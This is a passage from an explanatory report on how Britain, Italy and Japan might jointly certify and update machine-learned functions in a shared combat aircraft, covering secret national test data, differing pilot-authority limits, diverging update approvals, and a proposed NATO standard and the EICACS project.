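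As a workable compromise, each authority could audit its own nation's data against a common checklist and run its own secret tests on the finished network. The nations should agree on the pass marks beforehand, because a sound network with a 95% chance of passing each of three independent tests has only an 86% chance of passing all three.

#### National versions

Each nation could instead retrain F1 on its own data. That solves the secrecy problem but leaves three networks with different errors, so approval of the British one would be weak evidence for the Italian one. With three releases a year, the developers would have to test nine networks annually instead of three.

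The table of missile characteristics that could speed up F1's updates would also be a better solution here. The authorities could jointly approve one network for a stated range of speeds and turning abilities, and each nation could fill in its own secret entries in the table.

#### Different limits on authority

One nation might let F3 start a turn unless the pilot objects (PACT 4), while another requires the pilot to approve it first (PACT 3). The makers could build both options into the software and load a national setting that fixes the highest PACT level allowed. The stricter nation would need evidence that no fault can raise its limit. The other nation would need its own pilot trials, because results from pilots who approve each turn do not show how well pilots veto one. Exchange pilots would need particular care, since a pilot used to PACT 4 might not expect to have to press a switch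 under PACT 3.

#### Updates that only some nations accept

An update can be right for one nation and wrong for another, so their authorities can reach different decisions without either being mistaken. Suppose a new version of F2 raises survival against missile X from 70% to 85% but lowers it against missile Y from 90% to 86%. If Britain expects 80% of attacks to use X and the rest Y, its average survival rises from 74% to about 85%. If Japan expects 90% to use Y and the rest X, its average falls from 88% to about 86%.

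Different approval speeds can have the same effect even when every nation wants the update. In the two invented timetables for F1, approving a release takes 33 days with an agreed change plan and 185 days without one. If Britain has such a plan, Italy does not, and a release comes out every 122 days, Britain will replace each version 30 days before Italy starts using it, so the two air forces would never fly the same version. With a release every 182 days, they would share each version for about 30 days.

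War would widen the gap. In 2025, the European Defence Agency was preparing guidance on relaxing airworthiness rules in a crisis, under which each nation still decides for itself whether to declare one. A nation under attack could load an update within days while its partners kept to peacetime procedures. The partners should therefore agree in advance how many old versions Edgewing, or whichever company holds the design, will support. They also need a way to warn each other of a dangerous error when the recording that revealed it is secret. A warning such as "do not rely on F1 below 5,000 feet" would often be enough to protect pilots.

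| Evidence or decision | Who can judge it | What the other nations can do |
|---|---|---|
| Code, aircraft computer and F3's monitor | Any of the authorities | Accept one review |
| Shared training and test data | All of them | Audit the data jointly |
| Secret national data | The nation that owns them | Rely on its findings, without the data |
| Highest level of authority allowed | Each nation | Use their own setting |
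| Combat risk | Each nation | Make their own decision |

### A NATO standard and EICACS

Capdevila Llompart proposes a NATO standardisation agreement, or STANAG, to add military requirements to EASA's guidance. It would divide aircraft electronics into general, mission and weapon systems, with criteria suited to each. General systems would follow the civil approach. The agreement would also cover the balance between safety and the mission, attacks that poison training data, ethics and law, the handling of classified data, and possibly new AI levels for crews that include a mission operator.

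This would fill a gap, because two authorities could then at least use the same list of questions about F1. But the proposal comes from a master's thesis that applied only some of EASA's objectives, and to a system that nobody had built. NATO does not appear to have adopted it. Nations that disagreed about how much authority F4 should have could ratify a STANAG with reservations, so it would not settle the disagreement. Japan is not a NATO member, so the GCAP partners would have to adopt the text separately.

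EICACS, the European Initiative for Collaborative Air Combat Standardisation, is a project under the EU's European Defence Fund. Dassault leads it, and Airbus, Leonardo and Saab also take part. It mainly aims to develop standards that let crewed aircraft and drones from different countries work together. Capdevila Llompart counts it among the efforts to standardise military AI and suggests using it to develop further test cases, such as a surveillance drone. Common data formats would help F1 read a partner's sensor tracks, but they would not show that F1 ranks those tracks correctly. EICACS does not appear to have published requirements for certifying trained software. Britain and Japan are outside the fund, so any good result would reach GCAP mainly through Italy.
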